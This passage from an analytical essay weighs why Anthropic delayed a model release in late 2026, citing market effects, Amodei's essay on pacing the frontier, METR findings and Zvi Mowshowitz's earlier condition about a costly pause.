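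Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, but the rise doesn't settle the matter. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the stock whatever they thought of the delay.

The remaining explanation is that Amodei and his colleagues meant what they said. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that he had become convinced over the previous few months that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since roughly the summer. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the increase probably due to help from AI. Anthropic had also shown restraint before the summer. Amodei said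 in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a significant part of its lead by doing so. If that is accurate, Anthropic was holding back a model in the same month it dropped its commitment to pause.

Conviction and concern about security seem to explain the delay best, while the listing and political pressure better explain why Amodei presented it as he did on 30 November. The incidents are hard to separate from conviction because they probably contributed to it. The old commitment may have contributed too, if some people who argued for a delay had joined Anthropic because of it, but there is no direct evidence of that.

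The case is therefore fair evidence that a developer can accept a delay of several weeks without a standing commitment, but much weaker evidence about longer delays. Anthropic chose the length itself, when it was among the leading developers and could raise $81 billion from investors. The old policy would have tied the length of a pause to the state of the safeguards, with no upper limit. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have followed it in November or found reasons to say that no threshold had been crossed.

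In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause. His December comments on the company's record don't go that far. He wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances. The delay comes closer to meeting his condition on cost than on length. If Anthropic finds in January that its safeguards are not ready and keeps waiting while a competitor overtakes it, it will be much harder to say that the condition hasn't been met.
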